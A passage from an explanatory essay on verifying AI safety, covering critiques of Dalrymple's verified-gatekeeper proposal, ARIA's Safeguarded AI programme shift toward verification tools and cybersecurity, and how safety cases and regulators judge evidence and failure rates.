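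The first objection does not apply to every version of the proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to analyse the weights. They answer the second by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least explicit in a world model. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but they still need evidence. Estimating a world model's error rate by testing takes as many tests as estimating a violation rate of the same size.

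*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a fixed formal system cannot capture all the information that individual cases may contain, however much computing power is available. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit for gatekeepers, the programs that decide what an AI agent may do. A gatekeeper that approves only what it can prove safe can still be safe under these limits, but it will refuse some safe programs, which makes it less useful.

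*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave, but that further work may lead to practical ones.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director, but later cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

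By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. Ammann, by then its director, writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme's first application is now cybersecurity, where proofs are often about software, which avoids much of Dickson's objection about modelling the physical world. Ammann also treats two of the critics' points as open problems: how people can check the specifications and assumptions behind a proof, and how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

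### What safety cases accept as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for advanced AI.

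A limit on V(f) can support one claim in such an argument, for instance that a car breaks the braking rule in at most 0.03% of daytime scenes in Oxford. The argument must also connect the rule to possible accidents, and the test scenes to the roads where people will drive, before it can conclude that the car is safe. Feakins and colleagues find this kind of connection missing from one published framework for advanced AI, which presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but gives no argument linking the two.

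They also object to safety cases that developers write only after building a system. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its risks throughout the design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. On this view, 10,000 tests of a finished network without a violation would not be enough, even if the network met the required violation rate. The developer would also have to explain its choice of data and rules and its plans for monitoring the car in use.

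Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases for advanced AI harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

The failure probability that a regulator will accept depends on the industry. For safety-critical software, the British nuclear guidelines mentioned earlier would assume a failure probability of at least 0.01% per demand, and a limit of 0.03% is three times that minimum.

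Aviation does not yet have a settled method for neural networks. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to identify methods for guaranteeing that a model generalises and that its data are complete and representative. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers systems that assist people or work together with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the first proposal's general framework to the rules of each area of aviation.
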